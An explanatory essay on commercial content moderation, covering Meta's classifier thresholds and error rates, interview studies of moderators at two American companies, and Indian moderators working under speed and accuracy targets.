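# Field research on content moderation as combined human and machine classification

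## How platforms divide moderation between classifiers and people, and how researchers study it

Commercial content moderation is the paid screening of users' posts against a platform's rules. The term comes from the researcher Sarah Roberts and distinguishes this work from that of volunteers who moderate their own forums and groups. Large platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube use both software and people. The software is mostly classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a rule. Human moderators judge whether it does. Many of them work for a vendor, an outside company such as Accenture, Cognizant or TaskUs, often in a country where wages are lower. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical commercial moderator as someone who reviews hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, and has to memorise a complicated set of rules that keeps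 changing.

Software's share of moderation work depends heavily on the rule being enforced. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on this, and Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU for the first half of that year. Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of user content, excluding advertisements and marketplace listings, and software made 81% of the removals. Nearly half of the removals were for spam, and software made more than 99% of those. It made 15% of the removals for bullying and harassment and 11% of those for violence and incitement. Without spam, software's overall share drops to about 66%. These counts exclude posts that moderators reviewed and left up.

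In *Inside content moderation*, Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn describe algorithms that do the preliminary sorting and pass unclear or especially sensitive cases to human moderators. In theory, this gives moderators more time per case. They add that this often doesn't happen in practice, and that the cases left for people tend to be the most complex and distressing.

### One post, from upload to appeal

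Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published enough detail about its moderation system for a reader to follow a single post through it. The company's own descriptions give the order of the steps but not the settings.

When someone uploads a post to one of Meta's platforms, software first compares its pictures and text with a store of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. If it finds an identical or nearly identical copy, it usually removes the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates the difficulty of judging near matches with a misleading health story and a screenshot of it that includes the computer's menu bar. A third image looks almost the same, but someone has changed two words and the headline is now true. The software has to match loosely enough to catch the screenshot but strictly enough to leave the true version up.

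The classmate's photograph is new, so matching turns up nothing and a classifier scores it. At Meta the score and the action are separate: one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a different system determines what to do about the prediction. The company can therefore change how it treats a given score and leave the model alone. The simplest arrangement has two thresholds, a threshold being the score above which a system acts. Above the upper one, the software removes the post at once. Between the two, it sends the post to a queue, the list of flagged items waiting for a moderator. Below the lower one, the post stays up. (Meta also demotes some posts, which means that it leaves them up but shows them to fewer people.)

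Meta's descriptions give no values for these thresholds, but its announcements indicate the direction of some changes. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook said it planned to let software remove more posts on its own where there was an "extremely high likelihood of violation". In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking content down, which amounts to raising the upper threshold (quoted in Kayyali's *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

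A mocking caption will probably fall between the two. Whether it amounts to bullying depends on how the two teenagers get on, and Meta's *How review teams work* uses bullying as its example of a post that the technology might not classify with confidence. The post therefore joins a queue, which Meta orders by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. A nasty post with a small audience can presumably stay there for a while, and people go on seeing it in the meantime. Facebook (2019) listed the time that review takes as one of four reasons why harmful content reaches people, along with late detection, mistaken decisions and content that nobody detects or reports.

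Posts also enter the moderation queue through user reports. Moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on these reports, and Meta complains that too many of the reported posts were mild or plainly harmless. Software now settles some reports without a person, but Meta sends all formal notices under EU law that a post is illegal to people. Since January 2025, Meta has relied more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), so a violation of this kind that nobody reports may never reach a moderator.

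The moderator who opens the post decides whether it breaks a rule and marks which one. Meta provides aids such as highlighted slurs and notes on what a word means. It also divides its moderators by language, in very uneven numbers. For Facebook and Instagram together, it counted 3,045 for Spanish, 635 for German, one for Maltese and none for Irish, plus about 4,600 worldwide for material such as nudity that needs no particular language. A moderator who cannot settle a case can escalate it to someone with more authority, time or specialist knowledge, which at Meta means subject experts or the policy team. Some escalations go outside the company. *Within and Without* (Ahmad, 2019) cites a moderator of live video in India who said that videos showing a serious danger, such as a suicide attempt, went to an office in California, which would alert the local authorities within 24 hours.

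Auditors later review random samples of decisions made by both the software and the moderators. A moderator's accuracy score is the share of their decisions that an auditor agrees with, and employers commonly turn it into a target. Because the score measures agreement, a wrong decision counts as accurate if the moderator and auditor misread a rule in the same way.

If the moderator removes the photograph, the teenager can appeal. Facebook users in the EU made 2.25 million complaints about removed content in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 786,034 items. That is roughly 35%, since some restored items belong to complaints from an earlier period. According to the European Commission, 30% of 165 million appeals across platforms have succeeded since the Digital Services Act took effect. A user who loses an appeal can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the Act.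 Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which covers six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Few people reach this stage. Meta received 491 decisions about Facebook from such bodies in the first half of 2025. Of these, 295 went against Meta, and it implemented the outside decision in 32% of disputes.

The rule that the moderator marked becomes a training label, one of thousands from which the next version of the classifier learns. Before Meta lets a new classifier act on anything, it logs what the classifier would have done and has people check the log. This process makes the classifier imitate the moderators more closely, including their habitual mistakes, so the two layers can come to share the same errors. In 2026 Meta also began handing parts of the sequence to more advanced AI, including large language models, which can read a written policy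 and apply it to a post. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still make the riskiest decisions, including final appeals over disabled accounts.

### Errors when violations are rare

A false positive is harmless content that a system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it treats as harmless. Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. Prevalence is how common violations are, and when it is low, even a classifier that seems very good can have poor precision.

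If 0.1% of 10 million posts break a rule, there are 10,000 violations and 9,990,000 harmless posts. A classifier with 90% recall flags 9,000 of the violations. If it also flags 1% of the harmless posts (its false positive rate), that adds 99,900 posts. The queue then holds 108,900 posts, and only about 8% of them are violations.

A moderator who correctly judges 95% of violations and 95% of harmless posts then reviews the whole queue. She removes 8,550 violations and misses 450. She also removes 4,995 harmless posts, or 5% of them, so about 37% of her removals are wrong.

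| Stage | Violations | Harmless posts | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% |
| Removed by the moderator | 8,550 | 4,995 | 63.1% |

The general formula, with *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With these numbers that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%. Because *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. The moderator removes 95% of the violations she reviews and 5% of the harmless posts, so her decision to remove a post multiplies the odds that it is a real violation by 19, from about 1:11 to about 1.7:1. That is a big improvement, but more than a third of the removals are still wrong.

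The example generously assumes that every post has one right answer, that every flagged post goes to a person, with even the highest-scoring posts never removed automatically, and that moderators have time to review all 108,900 of them, which would take one moderator about 218 days at 500 a day. The most important assumption is that the two layers err independently, so the moderator misjudges 5% of harmless posts whether or not the classifier has already misjudged them. That is doubtful, because a slur that a group uses about itself can fool a classifier and a hurried moderator from outside the group for the same reason. If the moderator wrongly removed 20% of the harmless posts in the queue instead of 5%, 70% of all removals would be wrong.

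The platform can reduce wrongful removals by raising the threshold at which it flags posts. Suppose recall falls to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The queue shrinks to 16,990 posts, and after the same moderator reviews it, only 7% of removals are wrong. But 3,350 violations now stay up, compared with 1,450 before. Any threshold involves a trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations, and choosing one is a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse.

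Meta's measured precision is much higher than the example's. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. One reason is probably that so much of what Facebook removes is repetitive bulk spam. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, overall precision mostly reflects the areas with the most removals, so the company measures each type of violation separately before adding up the mistakes. Facebook's precision for bullying could therefore be much lower than 91%. The measurements also depend on people who label a sample of removals as right or wrong. According to Meta's *Precision*, these labellers make mistakes too, and a third labeller breaks the tie when two disagree.

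The same mistakes produce a much higher error rate when they are counted as a share of items removed rather than of items posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the rate as about one in ten of the items removed and less than one in a thousand of the items posted. In the worked example, the corresponding figures are 37% and 0.05%.

Meta also publishes an overturn rate, the share of automatic actions that it later reverses. In the EU in early 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook content, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Every language was above the combined figure, presumably because that figure also includes other actions, such as closing accounts. Meta calls the rate only "directionally approximate", since some reversals don't correct errors and some errors are never reversed. A low rate in a language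 might reflect good classifiers, few appeals, or both.

The 0.1% prevalence in the example is close to real figures. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) estimated hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11%, and in the second quarter of 2026 Meta put nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. Meta calculates prevalence from views, so a post that a million people see counts a million times as much as a post that one person sees, and a violation that software deletes before anyone sees it adds nothing. This is sensible for measuring exposure, but it means that Meta's prevalence can't be used as *p* in the formula above.

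Reported prevalence also changes when the way it is measured changes. Meta attributed rises in the third quarter of 2025 largely to better reviewer training, which altered how people labelled the samples. After January 2025, Facebook's removals of hate speech fell by 79% while its reported prevalence hardly changed. In *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, OHPI, an Australian group that campaigns against online hate, infers that either Meta had been removing huge numbers of posts that nobody would have seen, or the metric misses a lot of the harm. Meta also relaxed some of its rules that month, which could be a third explanation, because a post that no longer breaks a rule drops out of both counts.

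### What outsiders can find out

Meta calculates all of its own error figures, and researchers have few ways to check them. In *A risk worth taking*, Ahmad (2018) found that companies treat moderation practice as an industrial secret, arguing that secrecy protects the moderators' identities or the company's technology, or that disclosure would create more liability. In *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) reviewed research on moderation decisions that people and machines make together. He identified 14 factors that affect whether the human involvement is meaningful, but judged that researchers do not yet understand well enough what determines the quality of such decisions.

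Most field research here therefore consists of interviews. When a company does admit a visitor, she can see things that people describe badly from memory, such as how long a decision takes or who leans over to ask whom, though on a floor and a day of the company's choosing. Even studies with some observation in them may not get near a queue. A 2023 study by Denyer Willis combined 64 interviews with observation, and what the researcher observed was a group of trust and safety professionals from several companies. (Trust and safety is the industry's name for all the work of protecting users, moderation included.)

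Non-disclosure agreements affect who talks to researchers and what they discuss. Blackwell calls these contracts stringent but "questionably enforceable", and notes that frequent layoffs give employees another reason to keep quiet. She held design workshops with 33 practitioners, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 people and asked no questions meant to make them breach a contract. That is the right way to treat interviewees, but it makes thresholds, volumes and error rates unlikely to come up.

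Recruitment further narrows the range of people researchers hear from. Shulruff and Menking found their interviewees through invitations at professional events and through snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. Nearly three quarters had at least ten years of experience, 35 of the 47 lived in North America, and most were or had been managers or directors. More than a third had worked in moderation or customer service at some point. The sample suits a study of the middle and upper ranks of the profession, which was the purpose, but it would be a poor guide to night-shift work at a vendor. People who left on bad terms, or who know nobody in the field, are hard to reach this way, and people recruited through one another may well share opinions. Ahmad, who conducted 38 interviews in India over three and a half months, met a different obstacle. Many of the people she approached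 did not know the term "content moderation", so a search using that term would have missed them.

The makeup of the sample may affect the findings too. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described protecting users as a main motive, whereas Denyer Willis concluded that such professionals mainly protect their companies. The use of observation might explain the difference, since people's accounts of their motives can differ from their conduct in a meeting. The choice of people to study might also explain it, and two studies are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

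Another limit of interviews is that even a candid moderator sees only what reaches her queue. She can explain how she reads a rule and handles a doubtful case, and she knows a lot about the classifier's false positives because she clears them all day. But she sees its false negatives only when users report them. Interviews are therefore weak evidence of how often the whole system is wrong, though they are good evidence of how the work is done.

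Leaks can supply some of the missing numbers. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) opens with an error figure for Meta's terrorism classifiers that became public only because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. A company is unlikely to volunteer such a figure. But a leaked number describes one moment, was chosen by the leaker from among many others, and usually comes without an explanation of how it was calculated.

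Workers who talk to the press give more recent evidence, which companies tend to answer with statistics. In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's new AI systems often missed nuance and removed posts they should have left up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy across all posts can improve while decisions in some languages get worse, and the employees may be the ones who hear about those decisions.

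Transparency reports have the widest coverage, and outside accountants have examined some of them. In the opinion attached to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accountants found the company's figures fairly stated but cautioned that a different, equally acceptable method could produce materially different ones. The EU has tried to standardise the reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first standardised set, from eight platforms, with the 630 million records of individual decisions that the same platforms had sent to a public EU database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. Earlier research cited in the paper found that X, Facebook and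 Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their reports, but their database entries did not describe the corresponding actions as fully automated.

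## Two American moderation workplaces: MegaTech and FanBase

Transparency reports include the number of videos a platform removed, but not how moderators decided about videos that the rules didn't cover. Sarah Roberts has asked moderators about this at two American companies, which she gives the pseudonyms MegaTech and FanBase. MegaTech was a huge Silicon Valley firm whose users uploaded videos. Its moderators were temporary contractors who applied secret rules written by others. FanBase was a mid-sized chat platform whose moderators were employees with a real say in the rules. All the evidence on both companies comes from interviews, since no researcher watched a moderator work through a queue.

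### Seven interviews and four kinds of worksite

Roberts began studying content moderation in 2010, after reading a newspaper report about people in rural Iowa who screened uploads at a call centre. She put up flyers in the area and talked to local librarians, but no moderator volunteered. For her doctoral dissertation, *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014), she interviewed seven people from three companies where she could get access. Three had moderated at MegaTech, two worked for a Canadian firm that managed other companies' social media pages, and two came from a digital news company. She interviewed the MegaTech moderators over Skype between August 2012 and January 2013, while they were at home.

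Max Breen had left MegaTech about a year before his interview, Josh Santos was in the last week of his contract, and Caitlyn Brooks had been there for three months. All the names are pseudonyms. The three are not independent witnesses, because Max had recommended Josh for the job, but they saw the work at different stages and agree closely about the queues and tools. Several of Roberts's interviewees broke non-disclosure agreements by talking to her. She avoided asking about the worst things they had seen, partly because the question could do harm and partly because journalists were already asking it. Nobody from the team that wrote MegaTech's rules took part, which matters for the disputes described below.

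Roberts's book *Behind the Screen* (2019) grew out of her dissertation and has a chapter on Silicon Valley and a new one on Manila. She interviewed a group of moderators at a coffee shop in Manila (Jacobin, *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew*, 2019). In a Council on Foreign Relations talk, also titled *Behind the Screen*, she said she had since heard from people at about six firms who were certain that theirs was MegaTech. This is weak evidence that MegaTech's arrangements were common. In the same talk, she estimated the worldwide workforce at perhaps 100,000, extrapolating from figures that Google and Facebook had published.

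The dissertation sorts moderation workplaces into four types. In-house moderators work on the platform's own premises. Boutique firms manage other companies' brands online and moderate as part of that service. Call centres, many of them in the Philippines, handle both moderation and customer support. On "microlabor" websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, people around the world take on single tasks, and in 2011 one task paid a cent for judging an image. A company can use several types at once.

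These categories describe where moderators work, which doesn't reliably indicate who employs them. MegaTech's moderators counted as in-house although a vendor paid them, and FanBase's moderators would also count as in-house. The seven interviews also cover only the in-house and boutique types, and Roberts acknowledged that Western English speakers were the easiest for her to reach.

### From a user's flag to SecPol

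MegaTech recruited its moderators through three staffing companies, which looked for recent graduates of well-known universities, mostly in the humanities. Contracts lasted one year. After a compulsory three-month break, a moderator could return for one final year. Contractors wore red badges and employees wore white ones. The contractors had no health insurance through MegaTech, so they couldn't use the climbing wall in the lobby.

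Their work began when a user flagged a video. Automatic checks cleared or removed some of the flagged videos, and the rest reached the contractors in batches of ten. Software cut each video into 30 or 40 small stills, so a moderator could usually spot genitals or a severed head without pressing play, then apply the rule with a keyboard shortcut. Max reviewed 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day. An eight-hour shift allows 14 to 19 seconds for each, though he estimated that by the end he needed only one to three. Hate speech took longer because the offending remark could come at any point in a 15-minute video of someone talking to a webcam. The team tried to look at every flagged video within an hour.

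Software did much less at these workplaces than it does at Meta today. The tools that Roberts listed in 2014 searched text for banned words, estimated how much bare skin a picture contained, or matched copyrighted material. She considered automatic image recognition too difficult and too expensive for everyday review. At MegaTech, users did most of the searching for violations. Roberts (2016) points out in *Commercial Content Moderation* that on many platforms, violations therefore stay online by default until somebody complains.

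Moderators passed on videos they couldn't settle themselves. A video in Hungarian went to a Hungarian queue. If a moderator was unsure whether a video broke a rule, or thought it did but should perhaps stay up anyway, they sent it to a slower queue called Tier 2. Moderators used a shortcut to send videos of child sexual abuse, along with the videos' data, straight to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports. They sent suicide threats and other emergencies to the Security and Policy group, or SecPol, a team of four or five employees who wrote the rules and dealt with the police.

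SecPol also handled violations by important "partners", users who drew big audiences and shared in the advertising revenue. Ordinary accounts were banned after three strikes, but SecPol would contact a valuable partner and explain what had to come down. Max believed that the company never broke its rules for partners, though it might bend them slightly.

Josh thought the procedure for suicide threats was too cumbersome and introduced a faster one. By his recollection, the authorities credited the team with preventing nine suicides, out of about 800 videos. He noticed that the team heard back only when a case had ended well, so the moderators couldn't tell which reports they had escalated too late and couldn't learn from those mistakes. Max, a year earlier, had heard nothing, and in his exit interview he urged the company to tell moderators what became of their reports.

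About four months into Josh's contract, MegaTech moved its spam and pornography queues to a team in India. Josh estimated that these made up 60 to 70% of the volume. They were the easy cases, because a moderator can recognise either in half a second. The contractors in California kept the slow cases, and their performance figures collapsed because MegaTech had been rating them on how many videos they processed. Classifiers now affect moderators' work in the same way, by taking the easy cases and leaving the slow ones.

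### Secret rules and the people who disputed them

The internal rules ran to dozens of pages, and MegaTech kept them secret. Max gave the usual reason, that users who know exactly where a limit is will post right up to it. The vaguer public version also gave the company what he called "wiggle room". Roberts adds that publishing the rules would have revealed what sort of material the platform received.

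Contractors could question a rule by sending SecPol a video during the week, with a note asking why it was or wasn't allowed, or saying that it should come down even though no rule quite covered it. The two teams then met to discuss these cases. At the meetings, Max objected to the rule that blackface did not count as hate speech by default, and he estimated that he had "probably ten meltdowns" about it. SecPol always let him finish but never changed the rule.

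Roberts attributes the outcome partly to money, since a platform that seems too strict may lose users whose attention it sells to advertisers. Her inference is plausible, but SecPol might have given a different reason. "By default" also allows for removing a blackface video on other evidence of hatred, so the rule may have been less permissive than it sounds.

MegaTech left up very gory videos from Syria, many behind an age restriction, because activists there relied on the platform to show what was happening, but it removed similar videos from the drug war in Mexico. When Josh and another moderator complained, SecPol replied that the drug war wasn't newsworthy enough. Josh attributed the difference to one member of SecPol who cared a great deal about the Middle East.

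Caitlyn described the same difference in treatment, so the rule is fairly well attested, but only Josh gave this explanation for it. SecPol could have had at least one better reason. Josh said that people on both sides of the drug war were uploading murders and interrogations of hostages, and a platform that shows such videos may be spreading the killers' threats. Josh answered that the content was the same whatever the reason for posting it. He was right about the pictures, but whether a video is newsworthy depends on facts outside them, such as who filmed a killing and for whom. The contractors had little chance to learn those facts. Caitlyn said that she didn't really understand what was happening in Syria and would have had to read up on it outside work.

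In Josh's experience, a rule at MegaTech changed when it became a legal or public relations problem. He said the company left al-Qaeda's videos up until a newspaper reported it, and only then wrote a policy on foreign terrorist organisations. Managers told the contractors that they had as much say over policy as the employees, but Josh didn't believe it. Roberts described the industry similarly in her talk on the book, saying that headquarters codifies the decisions and expects workers to have "very little agency".

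Still, Josh had managed to change the suicide procedure. Judging by these few examples, contractors at MegaTech could change how cases were routed but not what counted as a violation.

He also thought he was at his best after four or five months, when he knew the rules thoroughly. After that, each discussion of an odd case made him more cautious and slower. He suggested this as one reason the company might want contractors to leave after a year. If he was right, MegaTech was losing its moderators at about the time they best understood where the rules failed, though their performance would have seemed to decline if measured by videos reviewed per day.

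### Queues, squads and second opinions at FanBase

For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2023), Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 members of FanBase's moderation team over Zoom in a single week of 2020. The team had about 40 people, all in the United States. Ten of the 19 interviewees had been there for seven months or less, but others were senior, including the lawyer who ran the policy team.

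FanBase consisted of millions of chat rooms, which had from a handful of members to hundreds of thousands, along with their own community moderators and standards. The company's team handled user reports, which it called tickets, and monitored rooms that might turn violent. Users chose a label for each report, and the label determined which queue it joined. Users therefore did the sorting that a classifier would do elsewhere, and they could get it wrong. Katie Warner, who led the anti-extremism team, began each ticket by working out whether the user was reporting a person, a message, an image or a whole room.

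Experienced moderators at FanBase had a target of 500 tickets a week. In a 40-hour week, that allowed nearly five minutes a ticket, compared with well under 20 seconds a video at MegaTech. The gap is real but somewhat misleading, because an extremism ticket could require reading through a whole room, while Miles Pham, an analyst, needed less than two seconds to recognise gore. FanBase's moderators also had to watch risky rooms in the same week.

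New moderators spent sixty days in training. They took classes, shadowed experienced colleagues and then did the work themselves while those colleagues watched. After six months an analyst became a specialist and began a research project in a chosen field. Senior staff could form "squads" for particular problems, including extremism, child sexual abuse, cybercrime, misinformation, spam, gore, self-harm and sexual images shared without consent.

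Moderators could opt out of some kinds of content. This let people limit what they saw, though somebody still had to take the tickets that others declined. Miles gravitated towards the most harmful material and wanted far more help with trauma than the company provided. (Interviews can record such a wish, but they can't measure clinical harm.)

Moderators routinely asked for help. Anyone on the team could post a question about a ticket in its chat room, and managers held office hours. Before deleting a very large room, a moderator had to ask for a second opinion in a separate channel and get a "plus one" from a colleague. This requirement is sensible because mistakenly deleting a large room affects far more users than removing one message. A second opinion is good for catching slips, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the whole team is inclined to make, and Adrian Williams, another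 analyst, said that as far as anyone could tell, the whole team leaned left.

### A malicious link and a false election claim

Bailey Bishop, an analyst, described how she handled a spam ticket. She first looked at the links in the reported message. Then she went into "admin mode", a layer of the software that showed the surrounding messages and their metadata, to check whether the content matched the user's report. This step protects people from mistaken or malicious reports. Next she ran the link through a virus checker. If the link was malicious, she deleted it and banned the person who had posted it.

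At each step the moderator answers a factual question, using a tool for the hardest. Two moderators who followed the same steps would nearly always reach the same result, which is why a company can automate such tickets or send them elsewhere, as MegaTech did with its spam. Bailey stressed that the tools for dealing with an extremist were quite different. Katie said that in those cases the moderator also had to weigh users' privacy against the chance that a room was full of hate speech.

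Claims about the 2020 American presidential election were much harder to moderate. "Stop the Steal" was the slogan of a campaign that falsely called the election stolen. Facebook and Twitter had started removing groups that spread the claim, a little too late in Adrian's opinion. The team noticed more of it in FanBase's right-wing rooms. FanBase had no settled policy on misinformation, so the moderators had to decide whether to act against the people who repeated the claim or the rooms that allowed it, how severely to act, and how to explain the decision to users.

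The team met as a group, regardless of seniority. Adrian argued that they were so worried about seeming biased against the right that they were giving these rooms too much leeway. But the team also had to consider whether its own politics were making everyone too emotional about the issue. They discussed the company's image too. The debate lasted an hour or two and, as Adrian remembered it, reached no real conclusion. The team seems to have eventually warned some individual users that the claim was false and that they shouldn't spread it.

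When the policy gave no answer, the moderators chose the mildest action available against the smallest target. A warning is easy to take back, which makes it a reasonable choice for people who can't agree, but it left the question about the rooms unresolved. Adrian didn't say whether the warnings had any effect, and the study includes no one else's account of the meeting.

Roberts and colleagues interpret the episode as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation, and they credit FanBase with valuing its front-line moderators enough to include them. The credit seems fair, since a few senior people could have settled the matter faster. Calling the episode an attempt at policy is generous, because a moderator who opened a similar ticket the next morning would have known that colleagues had issued warnings but would not have had a rule for when to issue them.

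### How practice became policy

An inconclusive meeting might have mattered less in FanBase's early days. Amir Bahar, a specialist, joined when the moderation team had 13 or 14 people. About ten of them would sit in a circle, talk about a problem for ten or twenty minutes and leave with a shared understanding. Nobody wrote anything down or announced a change, because everyone affected had been there.

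This stopped working during the pandemic, when FanBase's user numbers rose sharply and the company hired sixteen new analysts. The new analysts couldn't draw on an understanding that existed only in the heads of ten people. FanBase formed a policy team and standardised decisions, turning unwritten practice into policy largely because there were now too many analysts to rely on it.

Jordan Davis, the lawyer in charge of policy, had wanted the moderators to think of themselves as federal judges, who resolve the case in front of them but also consider each rule's effect on society and strike down the bad ones. Amir's comment that "FanBase doesn't make the rules, Trust and Safety at FanBase makes the rules" suggests that at least some of the staff felt they had that power. FanBase's circle had the freedom of judges but, unlike judges, kept no written record of its reasons for others to consult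 later.

Many of FanBase's choices also stemmed from one disaster. A few years before the interviews, far-right extremists used its chat rooms to plan a violent white supremacist event that left people injured and dead. FanBase set up the anti-extremism team to prevent another. Amir thought it was better to be a little too strict than so lenient that someone died and FanBase ended up in the newspaper. In effect, the team accepted more false positives to avoid a rare but terrible false negative, and some users complained that it acted too quickly.

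Bad publicity, or the fear of it, helped decide what the rules covered at both MegaTech and FanBase, despite their different structures. MegaTech's moderators received the resulting rules from SecPol, but FanBase's moderators shared the company's concern, and several felt personally responsible for keeping FanBase out of the news. People who make the rules may well protect their employer's reputation more eagerly than people who only apply them.

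### What the comparison can support

FanBase's moderators had more say than MegaTech's and, on the whole, spoke more warmly of their employer. The two workplaces differed in many other ways, so having more say may not be why FanBase's moderators spoke more warmly.

| | MegaTech | FanBase |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 3, in 2012–13 | 19, in 2020 |
| Company | Giant video platform | Chat platform with fewer than 250 staff |
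| Moderators' status | Contractors, one year at a time | Employees, many paid by the hour |
| Pace | 1,500–2,000 videos a day | 500 tickets a week |
| Doubtful cases | SecPol decided | Colleagues advised, or the team debated |
| Access | Personal contacts, despite non-disclosure agreements | Nearly half the team in one week |

Size is a rival explanation for the difference between the two workplaces. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) describes moderation as a craft that became an industrial process as platforms grew. At Twitter's scale, a one-in-a-million event happened 500 times a day, and a team can't hold a two-hour debate about each one. FanBase's history fits this account, since a policy team replaced its informal talks once it had 40 moderators. But MegaTech's contractors were also a small team, and they met regularly with SecPol without having the power to decide anything,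 so volume can't explain the whole difference.

Employment status is even harder to separate from autonomy. A company has little reason to spend sixty days training someone who must leave after a year, or to let them write rules that others will have to follow. Contractors also have little reason to make an extra effort. Josh refused extra projects because he had watched talented colleagues do excellent work for MegaTech and then lose their jobs when their contracts ended.

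Status may also explain what looks like an effect of powerlessness. Max remembered a talkative, friendly team that helped him cope. A year later, Josh described cliques that didn't eat lunch together, and he blamed competition for the white badges. SecPol had the final say in both years, so a lack of autonomy can't account for the change. FanBase's moderators earned an average of $90,000 a year, according to Jordan Davis. They resented how much more the engineers earned, but their own pay could explain some of the goodwill.

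The interviews also took place eight years apart. In 2012 hardly anyone outside the industry knew that the job existed. By the end of 2020 Facebook had agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit involving more than 11,000 moderators, and any company could see what neglect might cost. Most of FanBase's interviewees had held similar jobs elsewhere and said that FanBase treated them better. Tate Bronson, a supervisor, recalled that at a previous company the team handling child abuse material had to fight to stay out of the basement. These comparisons are useful because the same people have worked for several employers, though people may remember former jobs unkindly.

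Some of the difference in tone between the two workplaces could come simply from who was willing to talk, and on what terms. Interviewing almost half of FanBase's team in a week, including the head of policy, would be very hard without the company's cooperation, and people who talk with their employer's approval may hold back. FanBase's staff did complain about their pay and the lack of trauma care, so they did not hold back entirely, but more than half of them were recent hires who had little earlier experience at the company to compare with. At MegaTech, one interviewee had already left and another was leaving, and both had given up hope of a permanent job there.

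Roberts's dissertation contains a small comparison of the same person in two moderation roles. Melinda Green moderated comments for a news company in 2007 and 2008, and she also moderated an online forum as a volunteer. When a white man on the forum turned out to be posing as a Black woman, she and the other moderators changed the guidelines to forbid it. In the paid job she could only delete or report comments, and she called it "a very disempowering job". She clearly valued autonomy, but the users also differed. The forum's members had chosen to join and had agreed to its rules, while the news site's commenters were whoever turned up.

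Neither study counted errors, so they don't show whether FanBase's debates led to better decisions than SecPol's rulings or only made moderators happier. A company could test this by giving two teams the same queue and letting only one team revise the rules. It couldn't compare the teams by their accuracy scores, because auditors would be marking them against different rules. People outside both teams would need to judge which posts should have come down.

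## Moderators in India under speed and accuracy targets

At MegaTech, managers rated contractors on how many videos they got through. Moderators in India commonly have to meet an accuracy target as well. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 of them about how they reach a decision, and also watched moderators work over a shared screen. Screen sharing showed only one person's work at a time, a narrower view than a visit to a vendor's office would give, but it let the researchers count the steps in a task, which people rarely remember accurately.

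*Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) cites a 2014 estimate that more than a tenth of the world's content moderators were in India. *How AI is already reshaping working conditions* (Kleshcheva, 2026) puts the number of Indians who moderate content or label data for AI in the tens of thousands. Many Indian moderators are recent graduates who hope for a career in technology. Those Chatterjee interviewed assessed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, according to *Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025).

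Chatterjee and colleagues analyse the moderators' decisions as sensemaking, a term from organisational research for how people in an unclear situation settle on an interpretation good enough to act on. They identify four processes that shape these decisions. A moderator recognises a post as similar to earlier ones (pattern identification), brings her own sense of what is offensive (subjective perceptions), draws on what her colleagues know (shared knowledge) and looks for a quick way through the task (process optimisation). If an interpretation works, she keeps it for the next similar post. The researchers conclude that the decisions depend more on plausibility than on consistency, so two moderators might each have a defensible reading of the same post and treat it differently.

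The study also stresses that moderators work with several sets of policies. Platforms provide long internal guidelines, often secret and frequently revised, and supervisors add their own instructions. Over time, moderators reduce these to a list of "dos and don'ts" covering the violations nobody would dispute. The list is easy to remember and quick to apply, but it leaves out the posts that most need judgement.

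### Choosing the quicker action

*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), by the same researchers, describes a 28-year-old who moderated audio for an Indian social media platform. She said she would never recommend de-ranking content (showing it to fewer people) because it took too long. De-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. So she skipped content that the system had flagged for de-ranking. Impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

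If each of the two extra steps takes two seconds, de-ranking an item takes four seconds longer than removing it, or about a fifth of the time these moderators have for each item.

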